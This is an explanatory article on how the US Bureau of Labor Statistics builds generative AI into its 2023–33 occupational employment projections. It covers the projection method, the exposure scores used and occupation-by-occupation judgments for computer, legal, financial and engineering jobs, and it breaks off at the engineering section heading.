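# How the US Bureau of Labor Statistics builds AI into its job projections: the February 2025 Monthly Labor Review article

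## What the article explains and how BLS makes a job projection

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is the federal agency that counts the country's jobs. Every year its Employment Projections (EP) program also projects how many jobs each industry and occupation will have ten years later. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have asked whether those projections account for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code, images, video or sound. Three BLS economists addressed the question in February 2025 in the agency's journal, the Monthly Labor Review. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains how the program decides whether a new technology should change a projection, then works through that decision for several occupations.

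Those occupations belong to four groups: computer, legal, business and financial, and architecture and engineering. The article's tables list 17 of them, from software developers to people who appraise damaged cars, as examples rather than a full list of the jobs AI may affect. The analysis comes from the 2023–33 projections and reflects what EP staff knew in June 2024, when they were finishing those projections, about eight months before the article was published. Machovec and colleagues acknowledge that others could interpret the same evidence differently. The technical note in BLS's *Employment Projections* release of August 27, 2026, which covers 2025–35, still cites the article for how BLS handles AI.

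BLS lists students, parents, teachers, jobseekers and career counselors among the users of its projections, and it bases its career guide, the Occupational Outlook Handbook, on the same numbers. Policymakers use the projections when deciding which training programs to fund. BLS also says that every state's labor market office uses the national long-term projections as an input to its own projections.

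BLS's national judgments also shape state projections such as Oregon's. Cunningham (2026) explains in *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* that the state's 2024–34 projections adopt BLS's assumption of gradual technological change. They also apply BLS's "change factors", the numbers used to project how an occupation's share of an industry's jobs will change. Cunningham repeats BLS's reasoning about engineers and automated financial advice, partly in BLS's own words. If BLS has misjudged one of these occupations, Oregon's projections probably contain the same error.

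BLS is careful to call its figures projections, meaning that they describe what would happen under stated assumptions, rather than forecasts of what will happen. When the assumptions fail, the real numbers will differ.

### From population to industry jobs

The *Employment Projections* chapter of BLS's Handbook of Methods sets out six steps: labor force, aggregate economy, final demand, industry output, industry employment and occupational employment. Each step feeds the next, and staff repeat the sequence until the results are consistent.

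The labor force is the number of people working or looking for work. To project it, BLS multiplies the Census Bureau's projected population for each age, sex, race and ethnic group by the group's projected participation rate. To get that rate, analysts smooth the past rates, convert them to logits (the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p))), extend the trend in a straight line and convert back. Using logits keeps every projected rate between 0 and 100 percent.

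In the second step, BLS projects gross domestic product (GDP) and its main components using a macroeconomic model licensed from S&P Global Market Intelligence. BLS sets several of the model's inputs itself, including productivity growth, inflation and energy prices. The labor force from the first step is the main limit on growth. The third step splits GDP into purchases of particular goods and services. In BLS's illustration, a $20 sweater becomes $10 of demand for textiles and $10 for retail trade, because half the price is the shop's markup.

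Final purchases leave out the steel inside a car, since the buyer pays for the car. Step four puts the steel back with an input–output model, a set of tables showing what each industry buys in order to produce. The calculation is

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

where e is final demand for each commodity, B is the inputs each industry uses per dollar of output, D is the share of each commodity that each industry makes, I is the identity matrix and g is the output of each industry. The inverse adds up the whole chain of orders behind a purchase: the car, the steel for the car, the ore for the steel.

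In the fifth step, BLS estimates how many hours of labor each industry needs. The equations relate those hours to the industry's output, its wages relative to the price of its product, and a trend representing technological change. BLS uses separate equations for average weekly hours to convert total hours into jobs. Analysts then check the productivity growth that the result implies and can adjust an industry's projected employment where they expect technology to depart from its past pattern.

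### The full-employment assumption

The macroeconomic model has to reach full employment in the final year. BLS uses this term for an economy producing at its potential, with no unemployment due to weak demand, so the only people out of work are those moving between jobs. BLS makes this assumption because people use the projections to plan careers and training, and for that purpose long-term shifts between kinds of work matter more than whether 2033 falls in a recession.

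The assumption rules out mass unemployment before BLS considers the effects of AI. Total employment in the final year is roughly the projected labor force minus people between jobs, though the match is loose because one person can hold two jobs. In the 2023–33 projections, the total rises from 167.8 million jobs to 174.6 million, or 4.0 percent. BLS reached that figure without examining whether AI might cause mass unemployment.

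BLS works through a version of this in its 2026 technical note. If AI raised productivity growth by the same amount in every industry, output would be higher but projected employment would not change. If the gains differed by industry, the method could in principle show jobs moving between industries, but BLS writes that it has no data for estimating those differences. Total projected employment could fall if people gave up looking for work. But BLS extends participation rates from past trends, so workers whom AI had pushed out of the labor force would normally lower the projection only after survey data began to show them leaving.

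The projections can show some occupations growing while others shrink, but AI does not affect the projected total number of jobs.

### Staffing patterns and what changes them

In step six, BLS determines the mix of occupations, mainly using the National Employment Matrix, a table that divides each industry's jobs among detailed occupations. The matrix covers about 300 industries and 800 occupations, according to BLS's *Employment Projections Data Overview*. BLS publishes the matrix for both the base year and the projected year.

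For the base year, BLS takes each industry's total employment from one employer survey and divides it among occupations using another, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey. An industry's staffing pattern is the share of its jobs in each occupation, such as the percentage of law firm jobs held by paralegals. The OEWS survey doesn't cover self-employed, farm or private household workers, so BLS adds them from a survey of households.

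To work out what will change each pattern by the projected year, economists read articles and news stories, interview experts, and look at historical data and other people's projections. Where this research points to a structural change, they adjust an occupation's projected share of an industry's jobs up or down. When several trends affect the same occupation, BLS combines them into a single number for the change in share.

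BLS sorts the causes into five kinds. The examples in the table come from BLS's published reasons for its 2024–34 projections, one cycle after the set the article describes.

| Kind of change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | What the industry produces | Movie theaters expand their food and drink, so food service managers gain share there |
| Sourcing | Who employs the workers | Companies contract out human resources work, so human resources specialists gain share in temporary help firms |
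| Productivity | How an occupation produces its output | Estimating software makes the work more efficient, so cost estimators lose share |
| Occupational substitution | Which occupation does the task | Other computer occupations take over programming tasks, so computer programmers lose share in computer systems design |
| Capital/labor substitution | Whether labor or capital does the task | Specialized software automates some compensation and benefits work, so managers in that field lose share |

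These categories are less distinct than they look in the table. BLS files insurance claims adjusters under productivity change, explaining that software and AI "will automate much of this work", but that could as easily be called capital/labor substitution. The label doesn't affect the arithmetic, since the share goes down either way.

AI can also raise an occupation's share. In the same list, BLS raises the share of training and development specialists because it expects AI to increase the need for continuous training. It also raises the share of computer systems analysts because businesses are investing in the networks that AI requires.

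### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how an adjustment works. An industry has 10,000 jobs, and BLS projects 4 percent growth over the decade, to 10,400. One occupation holds 500 of the jobs in the base year, or 5 percent. Analysts conclude that AI will let fewer of these workers do the same work, so they cut the occupation's share by a tenth, from 5 percent to 4.5 percent.

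| | Base year | Projected year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 10,000 | 10,400 | +4.0% |
| The occupation's share | 5.0% | 4.5% | −10% of the share |
| The occupation's jobs | 500 | 468 | −6.4% |
| All other occupations' share | 95.0% | 95.5% | +0.5% of the share |
| All other occupations' jobs | 9,500 | 9,932 | +4.5% |

The occupation shrinks by 6.4 percent even though its industry grows, because 1.04 × 0.90 = 0.936. When the industry grows 4 percent, the occupation loses jobs if its share is cut by more than about 3.8 percent. With a smaller cut, it still adds jobs, but fewer than it would have without AI. So a projected increase doesn't mean that BLS saw no effect from AI.

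The last two rows follow from the rule that the shares in an industry must sum to 100 percent. Without the adjustment, the occupation would have had 520 jobs in the projected year. With it, the occupation has 468, and the other 52 jobs go to the remaining occupations in the industry, whose combined share rises from 95 to 95.5 percent. If those occupations' shares rise in proportion, one that began with 20 percent of the jobs, and that the analysts did not adjust, goes to about 20.1 percent and ends up with 2,091 jobs instead of 2,080. BLS staff review these changes to catch any that make no sense for the industry.

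AI can also enter the calculation through the industry's total employment. BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, which has called AI "Super Intelligence or SI" since November 30, 2026, describes both routes. If a technology makes a whole industry more productive, the industry needs fewer workers for a given output, and its employment grows more slowly or falls, depending on how fast output grows. Suppose the invented industry shrinks by 2 percent, to 9,800 jobs, and the analysts make the same cut in the occupation's share. The occupation then has 441 jobs, a fall of 11.8 percent, and this time the other occupations lose jobs too. The economy's total must still match the full-employment figure from step two, so other industries gain the jobs this one loses.

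### How much of an adjustment BLS publishes

BLS publishes its reasons in the list behind the five examples above. Each entry gives the occupation, the industry, the kind of change, its direction and a sentence of explanation, but not its size. For example, readers can learn that the share of claims adjusters "decreases" because of AI and other software, but not whether the analysts cut it by 3 percent or 30 percent.

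BLS used to be more open about how it made these judgments. Its *Factors Affecting Industry Employment and Occupational Utilization, 2006–16* includes the guidelines that kept analysts consistent across hundreds of such judgments. A small change meant 10 percent of an occupation's share in either direction, a moderate change 20 percent, a large one 35 percent and a very large one 50 percent. The cut in the invented example was small on that scale, and a very large cut would have taken the occupation from 500 jobs to 260. The current handbook chapter has no such scale. For 2018–28, BLS also released *Factor analysis* (2019), with tables showing how much employment in each industry or occupation would have changed if only one factor in the projection had changed.

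Readers can recover some of the missing information from an archived copy of the 2023–33 matrix, BLS's *Employment Projections 2* (2025). It gives the percent distribution of jobs for both 2023 and 2033, and dividing an occupation's later share by its earlier one gives the net change. But that figure combines the analysts' adjustment to the occupation with the rescaling caused by adjustments to other occupations. The second occupation in the example would show a small gain in share that no analyst had chosen. The net change also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of an aging population or outsourcing. BLS states that users cannot isolate the effect of a single technology from its projections, so the written reasons are the main public evidence of what the analysts thought AI would do to an occupation.

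## How BLS judges AI's effect on tasks and the speed of adoption

In each case study, the analysts get from a new AI tool to a projection by roughly the same route. Machovec and colleagues don't number the steps, but they amount to five questions:

1. Which occupations does AI expose, meaning that it could assist with or complete some of their work?
2. Which of an occupation's tasks could AI do or speed up?
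3. Would cheaper output lead customers to buy more of it?
4. What keeps people in the work, such as a legal duty to review it or clients who want to talk to a person?
5. Is the evidence clear enough to change the projection?

The judgment is qualitative throughout. The article contains no score for any task, and no stated share of exposed tasks triggers an adjustment.

### Choosing which occupations to research

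There are too many occupations for EP staff to study each one closely for the effects of one technology, so they used published exposure scores to decide which ones to examine. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics presentation hosted by the National Academies, describes this approach. The first set of scores came from *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021). Staff later updated it with the 2024 version of the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023).

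It isn't certain which scores BLS used for the article. The presentation's charts cover the 2024–34 projections, one cycle after the article's, and Machovec and colleagues don't mention a screen. They cite a different paper by Felten and colleagues, from April 2023, but only to support the point that researchers had identified more occupations that AI might affect. Staff probably used the 2021 scores for the article's cycle and added the newer ones for the next.

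The 2021 scores start from ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation and language modeling, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. The abilities come from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. Survey respondents judged how closely each application related to each ability. Adding up the ten answers gives an ability's exposure, A, and an occupation's score is a weighted average over its abilities:

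score = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

L and I are O\*NET's ratings of how prevalent and how important the ability is in that occupation. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that people associate with AI, regardless of its actual tasks.

These scores predate ChatGPT. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) recalculated them with all the weight on language modeling and none on the other nine applications. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, but only four occupations appear in both top 20s. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries led the original ranking, while telemarketers and college teachers of English and foreign languages led the new one.

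Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks instead of abilities. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a person needs for each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks by at least half without lowering quality. In the most widely used version, a task counts as 1 if an LLM alone would be enough, as one half if it would take extra software built around the LLM, and as 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two scored 1, four scored one half and four scored 0, would get (2 + 4 × ½) / 10, or 0.4. Its score would be 0.2 if only the tasks that need just an LLM counted, and 0.6 if the tasks that need extra software got full credit.

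The choice of one half as the weight matters a lot. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 under different weights. They also built their own index, in which seven AI models rated O\*NET tasks against a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software. The version shown here also accounts for how people use Anthropic's model Claude.

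| Weight on tasks that need extra software or image understanding | Workers above 0.5, Eloundou and colleagues' scores | Workers above 0.5, Mouchel and colleagues' index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle which row is right, because the weight represents how much credit to give software that doesn't exist yet. Individual occupations also shift between the older scores and the new index. At the usual weight of one half, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86, and court reporters drop from 0.96 to 0.21.

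*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares seven measures of AI exposure, including its own, and finds that they rank jobs differently. The two that BLS used are among the closest pairs, since both estimate what AI could do in principle. But a measure that matches job tasks to AI patents ranks wastewater treatment operators as the most exposed. Exposure rises with pay in the 2021 scores but falls with pay in an older measure by Frey and Osborne.

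For BLS, a score that is too low usually does more harm than one that is too high, which only wastes some research time. When a score is too low, staff may never look at the occupation, and its past trend carries on into the projection. The scores are also dated, since both sets assume AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, as BLS notes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

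### From exposed tasks to fewer jobs

Exposure measures show whether automating a task is feasible. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues point out that these measures leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. BLS tries to cover these factors with its remaining questions.

AI's effect on an occupation depends partly on how much of the job the exposed tasks take up. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, which BLS published in 2022, the economist Michael Handel notes that lawyers spent only about 4 percent of their billed hours on document review, the one task that the researchers Dana Remus and Frank Levy considered strongly open to automation. Machovec and colleagues give no such time shares. They also expect AI to affect mainly occupations whose core tasks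 generative AI can easily replicate "in its current form", meaning as of June 2024, though their projection runs to 2033.

The effect of cheaper output on employment depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI lets each worker produce 25 percent more. The same output then needs 20 percent fewer workers, so employment holds steady only if customers buy 25 percent more. If wages are the only cost and firms pass on all the savings, the price falls by 20 percent. If wages are only half the cost, the price falls by just 10 percent, so customers have to be about twice as sensitive to price to buy the same extra amount.

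Machovec and colleagues don't estimate this sensitivity for any occupation. For software developers, for example, they accept that productivity could grow faster than demand but find "no clear evidence to support this conjecture". They have no estimate showing that demand will keep up either, so in practice they place the burden of proof on the case for job losses.

The argument from human review is also incomplete. Regulations require professional engineers to approve work done with AI, and lawyers have to check documents for invented facts. These requirements keep people in the process but don't determine how many are needed. If AI drafts in an hour what three engineers used to draft in a week, one engineer might be able to review it all. The argument for continued employment growth then depends again on demand, or on review taking nearly as long as the original work.

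### The evidence behind the judgments

The article has 49 notes, sorted by kind below. Two notes are counted twice because each cites two kinds of source.

| Kind of source | Notes | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS data, methods and articles | 11 | How occupations changed in the past | Whether AI will follow the same pattern |
| Research papers | 9 | Findings from a particular setting | Whether employers elsewhere will hire fewer people |
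| Surveys | 6 | What respondents use, expect or plan | What they go on to do |
| Consultancies, technology vendors, trade and general press | 25 | That a tool exists, and what sellers or commentators think it can do | How many hours it saves, who will buy it and what happens to staffing |

Just over half the notes cite material that often comes from people with something to sell or promote. The sources on electrical engineering include company pages from Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Machovec and colleagues attribute the estimate that 44 percent of legal tasks could be automated to a 2023 study, but the figure comes from a Reuters column. They also report hearing from researchers, economists and professors that poor data infrastructure is the greatest obstacle to using AI, but the note cites a report by Redgate, a database software company.

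This doesn't make the article's conclusions wrong. In mid-2024 there was little other evidence for most of these occupations. A vendor's product page is decent evidence that software can now estimate car damage from a photograph, but poor evidence for a ten-year change in employment. Vendors also tend to exaggerate what their tools can do, which may be one reason BLS discounts predictions of rapid displacement.

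The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026) lists a broader range of sources: government data, professional or scholarly articles, and interviews with experts. Apart from the remark about data infrastructure, the February 2025 article shows little evidence of the interviews, so readers can't check how much BLS relied on them.

### Why BLS expects gradual change

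For every occupation, BLS assumes that technology will keep advancing at its historical pace. Machovec and colleagues add that displacement "tends to take longer than technologists typically expect", because employers need time to work out how to use a new tool. They also note that tasks can change without jobs disappearing, as with smartphones, which altered many workplaces but probably eliminated few jobs. EP staff therefore generally adjust a projection only when their research gives "clear expectations" of an effect on employment. Neither the article nor BLS's later guidance defines how clear those expectations must be.

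Handel's study is the main evidence for this view, and BLS still cites it. Handel collected 28 occupations that widely cited works on automation gave as examples of jobs at risk. The study compares actual growth since 1999 with BLS's projections for 2008–18 and 2019–29 for all of them except radiologists, whom BLS doesn't count separately. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, warned in 2016 that the outlook for radiology jobs over the next five to ten years was quite negative. By 2019 the number of radiologists mainly treating patients had risen from 36,493 to 37,068.

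For the occupations as a group, BLS's 2008–18 projection was almost exactly right. For many of them individually, it was far off.

| | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations in the economy | +10.1% | +6.6% |
| Handel's occupations as a group | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| Personal financial advisors | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
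| Laborers and freight movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

Across the 26 occupations with both projected and actual figures, the projections were off by an average of about 15 percentage points. These errors cancel out in the group total, which is reassuring about mass unemployment but would have been little help to a student choosing programming in 2008. BLS projected a small decline in programming jobs, but the occupation lost two-fifths of them. Handel warns that offshoring makes it hard to attribute those losses to automation.

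Handel concludes that this record gives no reason to think the projections to 2029 systematically underestimate job losses. That seems fair for the group, especially as the whole economy grew more slowly than BLS had projected. Steep declines were also uncommon. Occupations that shrank at a rate of at least 25 percent per decade between 1999 and 2018 held only 9 percent of jobs at the start of that period. But the employment data end before generative AI arrived, so they can show gradual displacement only by earlier technologies.

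### Two precedents

Machovec and colleagues cite two earlier decisions to support their approach. In the first, BLS anticipated the spread of digital cameras and projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, from 86,300 to about 65,900, although the historical data showed no decline yet. Employment actually fell by about 67 percent, to 28,800.

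The analysts correctly projected a decline but greatly underestimated its size. This was supposed to be an easy case, because the product was already replacing its predecessor and had a clear path to adoption. On the scale that BLS published for 2006–16, a "very large" change was only 50 percent of an occupation's share, so the largest standard adjustment would not have produced a 67 percent fall on its own. The example supports making adjustments before the data show a decline, but it fits poorly with the claim that displacement is usually slow.

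The second decision, which proved right, was not to adjust its truck driver projections for autonomous vehicles. In the 2010s many people expected these vehicles to replace truck drivers, but BLS judged that regulation and public safety concerns would delay any effect. Employment of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. In February 2025, Machovec and colleagues still described autonomous trucking as a developing technology that had not meaningfully affected employment.

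Driverless trucks may be a poor guide to how quickly chatbots will be adopted, however. Regulators must be confident in a driverless truck before it can do any work, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot immediately. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the share of Americans using generative AI at almost 40 percent within about two years of ChatGPT's release. But reorganizing a company around a tool is a much bigger step than using it, and BLS's case for gradual change now depends mostly on how long that reorganization takes.

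### If AI advances faster than past technologies

The main objection to this approach is that a method built on historical relationships can't represent a sharp break with history. BLS concedes in its August 2026 technical note that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. It still assumes the historical pace because it lacks data on differences between industries, and it considers adjusting that pace without such data "highly speculative".

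The differences matter more than the size of the gain because of the full-employment assumption. An industry's jobs equal its output divided by its output per worker:

jobs = output / output per worker

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 20 percent in every industry. Producing the same output would then take a sixth fewer workers. But the model requires full employment, so total output must also grow by 20 percent. If each industry's output grows by 20 percent, each keeps the same number of jobs. A 200 percent gain, matched by equal growth in each industry's output, would also leave projected employment unchanged. This result depends on people buying goods and services in the same proportions as they get richer, which they generally don't.

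Suppose two industries have 100 workers each, and AI raises output per worker by 40 percent in the first and not at all in the second. If customers keep buying equal amounts of the two products, the first industry ends up with about 83 workers and the second with 117. If customers instead divide their spending equally, they buy more of the product that has become cheaper, and both industries stay at 100 workers if wages are the only cost. BLS would therefore need to know how customers respond in each industry as well as how much productivity rises there.

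BLS has good reason not to guess for all 300 or so industries at once, but it has judged individual industries. Machovec and colleagues attribute the slow projected growth of legal services, 1.6 percent over the decade, partly to law firms' adoption of AI tools.

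## What BLS concluded for each group of occupations

Insurance claims adjusters are the simplest case in the article, because AI saves labor and little offsets the savings. An adjuster works out how much an insurer should pay for a damaged house or car, which traditionally meant visiting the site and preparing an estimate. Insurers now send drones to photograph some sites, and AI can produce a first payout estimate from the photographs, as well as summarize policies and other documents. Machovec and colleagues conclude that insurers will need fewer people to handle claims. BLS projects that employment will fall 4.4 percent, from 345,200 jobs in 2023 to 330,000 in 2033.

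In its list of reasons for the next projections, for 2024–34, BLS likewise expects software and AI to automate much of adjusters' work. The projected 4.4 percent decline in their employment from 2023 to 2033 is small for such a job. If insurers receive as many claims in 2033 as they did in 2023, each adjuster will handle only 4.6 percent more. If the number of claims grows by 10 percent, each will handle 15 percent more. The decline is probably small partly because adjusters have other duties. They also interview claimants and witnesses, look at police reports and negotiate settlements, according to the BLS career guide page *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*.

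Lower prices don't create much more work for adjusters either. Making estimates cheaper doesn't increase the number of accidents, so most of the labor saved means fewer jobs. In its career guide, the Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that more floods and fires could add some demand, which Machovec and colleagues don't discuss.

Auto damage appraisers use the same kind of software, and BLS projects a steeper decline for them, of 9.2 percent. They mainly inspect damaged vehicles and estimate the cost of repairs, and an adjuster then uses the estimate in the settlement. Software that estimates repair costs from a photograph can therefore do much more of an appraiser's job than of an adjuster's.

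### What offsets the labor AI saves

For most of the other occupations, Machovec and colleagues describe something that makes up for the saved labor. Four forces recur:

- AI makes a product or service cheaper, so customers buy more of it.
- AI creates work of its own, since companies need people to build AI systems and organize the data they use.
- Regulations or professional duties require a person to check what AI produces.
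- Clients prefer to deal with a person.

BLS also expects demand to grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an aging population and a modernized electrical grid. This growth doesn't mean that AI saves less labor, but it accounts for much of the agency's optimism about jobs for engineers and financial advisors.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2023 | Projected change, 2023–33 | Percent | What offsets AI, according to BLS |
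|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,692,100 | +303,700 | +17.9% | Lower prices; work created by AI |
| Personal financial advisors | 321,000 | +55,000 | +17.1% | Older clients who prefer people |
| Database architects | 61,400 | +6,600 | +10.8% | Work created by AI |
| Financial and investment analysts | 347,400 | +33,100 | +9.5% | People make the final investment decisions |
| Electrical engineers | 189,100 | +17,200 | +9.1% | Demand for grid updates and electric vehicles |
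| Electronics engineers, except computer | 98,700 | +8,900 | +9.1% | Demand for electronic systems |
| Database administrators | 80,500 | +6,600 | +8.2% | Work created by AI |
| Aerospace engineering technologists and technicians | 11,000 | +900 | +7.9% | Quality-control rules; demand for air travel |
| Civil engineers | 341,800 | +22,100 | +6.5% | Required review; demand for engineering services |
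| Aerospace engineers | 68,900 | +4,100 | +6.0% | Quality-control rules; demand for air travel |
| Lawyers | 859,000 | +44,200 | +5.2% | Review; clients who prefer people; lower prices |
| **All occupations** | **167,849,800** | **+6,739,200** | **+4.0%** | |
| Budget analysts | 50,800 | +2,000 | +3.9% | Discussions that need a person |
| Electrical engineering technologists and technicians | 99,600 | +3,000 | +3.0% | Demand for electronic systems |
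| Paralegals and legal assistants | 366,200 | +4,300 | +1.2% | None specific to paralegals |
| Credit analysts | 73,700 | −2,800 | −3.9% | None |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 345,200 | −15,200 | −4.4% | None |
| Auto damage appraisers | 10,500 | −1,000 | −9.2% | None |

The 17 occupations in the article's four tables had about 5.0 million jobs in 2023 and are projected to gain about 493,000, or 9.8 percent. These totals are summed from the tables, since BLS doesn't publish them. Software developers account for about 62 percent of the gain. Employment in the other 16 occupations is projected to grow by 5.7 percent, which is still faster than in the economy as a whole. The three occupations projected to decline lose about 19,000 jobs in total.

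### Computer occupations

Software developers can use generative AI to write, test and document code, improve data quality, and draft "user stories", which describe how a feature would help the person using it. Machovec and colleagues expect demand for software to outweigh the labor AI saves, partly because AI makes software cheaper and partly because companies will need developers to build and maintain AI systems.

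If AI makes developers more productive, demand for their output has to grow by more than 17.9 percent for their employment to grow by the projected 17.9 percent. If each developer produces the same amount in 2033 as in 2023, demand has to grow by 17.9 percent, or 1.7 percent a year. The required growth rises to 47 percent if AI raises output per developer by 25 percent over the decade, and to 136 percent, or about 9 percent a year, if output per developer doubles. Machovec and colleagues don't say how large a productivity gain they assumed, so readers can't tell how much extra demand the projection depends on.

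Database architects design the systems that hold an organization's data, and database administrators keep those systems running and secure. AI can generate code for them, help connect systems and make predictions from the data. In Redgate's 2024 survey, more than half of respondents were using or considering AI to make database work more productive. But companies' data often sits in several separate systems, and they have to organize it before they can make good use of AI. Machovec and colleagues expect this work, along with the growth of cloud computing, to outweigh the labor that AI saves.

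That argument is plausible for the first few years. But combining a company's scattered databases is largely a one-time job, and many companies could finish it well before 2033. After that, growth would continue only if the new systems needed more upkeep than the old ones, even with AI doing some of it. In its list for the following cycle, BLS lowers database administrators' share of jobs because of automation and because their tasks are being merged into other roles.

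### Legal occupations

Law firms already use AI to review contracts, do legal research and search documents during discovery, the pretrial stage when each side obtains evidence from the other. In a 2023 survey that Machovec and colleagues cite, 67 percent of legal, tax and accounting professionals expected AI to have a high or transformational impact on their profession within five years.

The economists see lawyers as better protected from AI than paralegals. Lawyers have to check AI's drafts for errors and make sure that each document says what the client intended. Clients may also want legal advice from a person. AI gives lawyers more time for trial preparation and networking, and lower bills may help firms compete for clients. The article describes none of these protections for paralegals. A lawyer who used to check a paralegal's research can check AI's research instead, so the need for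 review protects lawyers more than paralegals.

In its 2024–34 list, BLS says it lowers paralegals' share of jobs because technology, including AI, increasingly automates research and document preparation. The 2023–33 projection still shows paralegals gaining 4,300 jobs because demand for legal services is growing.

BLS projects that employment of lawyers will grow 5.2 percent, but that total employment in the legal services industry, which employs more than half of them, will grow only 1.6 percent. If employment of lawyers in the industry grew no faster than its total employment, employment of lawyers elsewhere would have to grow by at least 8.8 percent. BLS must therefore expect lawyers to make up a larger share of the industry's workers, or their employment to grow much faster outside it, or both. Machovec and colleagues don't say which, but they do say that the 5.2 percent is lower than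 in the previous two sets of projections because they now expect modest productivity gains.

### Business and financial occupations

Credit analysts study borrowers' finances and prepare reports that help lenders decide whether to make a loan. A credit rating combines many pieces of financial information into one score, which is a task AI is good at. Machovec and colleagues expect AI to produce scores and reports faster and more accurately, and they don't identify anything that would make up for the lost work.

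Financial and investment analysts also study financial data, but BLS projects 9.5 percent growth for them. Some firms already leave much of their trading to algorithms. Others make long-term investments after a team of analysts has weighed a wide range of information, and Machovec and colleagues expect people to keep making the final decisions at these firms. But each decision may need fewer analysts if AI prepares the comparisons that junior analysts used to.

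Budget analysts work mainly for government agencies. AI can speed up their reviews and produce charts for presentations, but the economists consider it less suited to discussing a proposed budget's details and alternatives. BLS projects employment growth of 3.9 percent, almost exactly the average for all occupations.

### Will older clients avoid robo-advisors?

Personal financial advisors face a more direct competitor in robo-advisors, apps that give automated advice on how much to spend, save and invest. Machovec and colleagues accept that these apps can compete with advisors at their core tasks, but BLS still projects 17.1 percent growth for advisors, second only to software developers.

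BLS argues that robo-advisors are most popular with younger people, who tend to have simpler finances. Older people have more savings and more complicated decisions, and they reportedly trust the technology less. As the population ages, the people most likely to want a human advisor will make up more of the market.

Machovec and colleagues cite two sources for the claim about older people. In a 2023 survey by the financial website Investopedia, only 5.9 percent of robo-advisor users were in their sixties or older. They also cite a 2020 study for the finding that older adults' use of robo-advisors is "very limited".

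In *Exploring Factors Influencing Older Adults’ Willingness to Use Robo-Advisors*, Wang and Pradhan (2020) surveyed 154 Americans aged 50 or over, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. Participants watched two Charles Schwab videos about robo-advisors and then answered questions about their attitudes. Those who trusted robo-advisors more were more willing to use them, and those who felt more anxious were less willing. Wang and Pradhan state in their conclusion that uptake is very limited, but they present no data on how many older people use robo-advisors.

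The study offers BLS some support, since Wang and Pradhan report that most participants were more comfortable with a human advisor. But they surveyed no younger people, so their results can't show that trust falls with age. Most of the participants who had never used a financial app said they didn't know such apps existed, so they could start using one after hearing about it.

There is stronger evidence that older people will accept automated advice when a human advisor is also involved. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, studied 82,526 investors who joined Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services between 2015 and 2017. Their average age was 63, and half were 65 or older. Software chose and rebalanced their portfolios, but a human advisor explained the plan before they joined and could adjust it within limits. In early 2019, Vanguard's service was the largest hybrid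 of this kind in the world, with $115 billion under management, compared with $11 billion at Wealthfront, which had no human advisors.

These investors aren't typical of older Americans, because all of them had managed their own investments at Vanguard. Still, their age is evidence against the idea that older people avoid the technology. Rossi and Utkus also found that contact with human advisors made investors much more likely to join and less likely to leave. BLS therefore seems right that older clients want a human advisor, but wrong to treat advisors and software as alternatives. If software does the portfolio work, each advisor can probably serve more clients, so the number of advisors could grow more slowly than the number of people who want one.

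The age argument also assumes that today's younger users will switch to human advisors as they get older and richer, but some may not. Wealthfront's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, reports client retention of over 95 percent in each of the last two fiscal years. At 95 percent a year, about 60 percent of clients would remain after a decade. The figure is limited evidence because Wealthfront counts anyone who keeps money in an account, including a cash account, and some of those clients may also hire a human advisor.

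This assumption matters less for 2033 than for later projections, because Wealthfront aims its service at people born after 1980, and the oldest of them will be only 52 in 2033.

The occupation's history also supports BLS's projection. Wealthfront, one of the first digital-only services, was founded in 2008, yet the number of personal financial advisors grew by 30 percent over the next ten years. In the 2024–34 list, BLS raises advisors' share of jobs in two financial industries because the population is aging, but notes that robo-advisors will partly offset the gain. The number of advisors therefore seems likely to grow, but the evidence about older clients is too weak on its own to support a figure as high as 17.1 percent.

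### Architecture and engineering occupations

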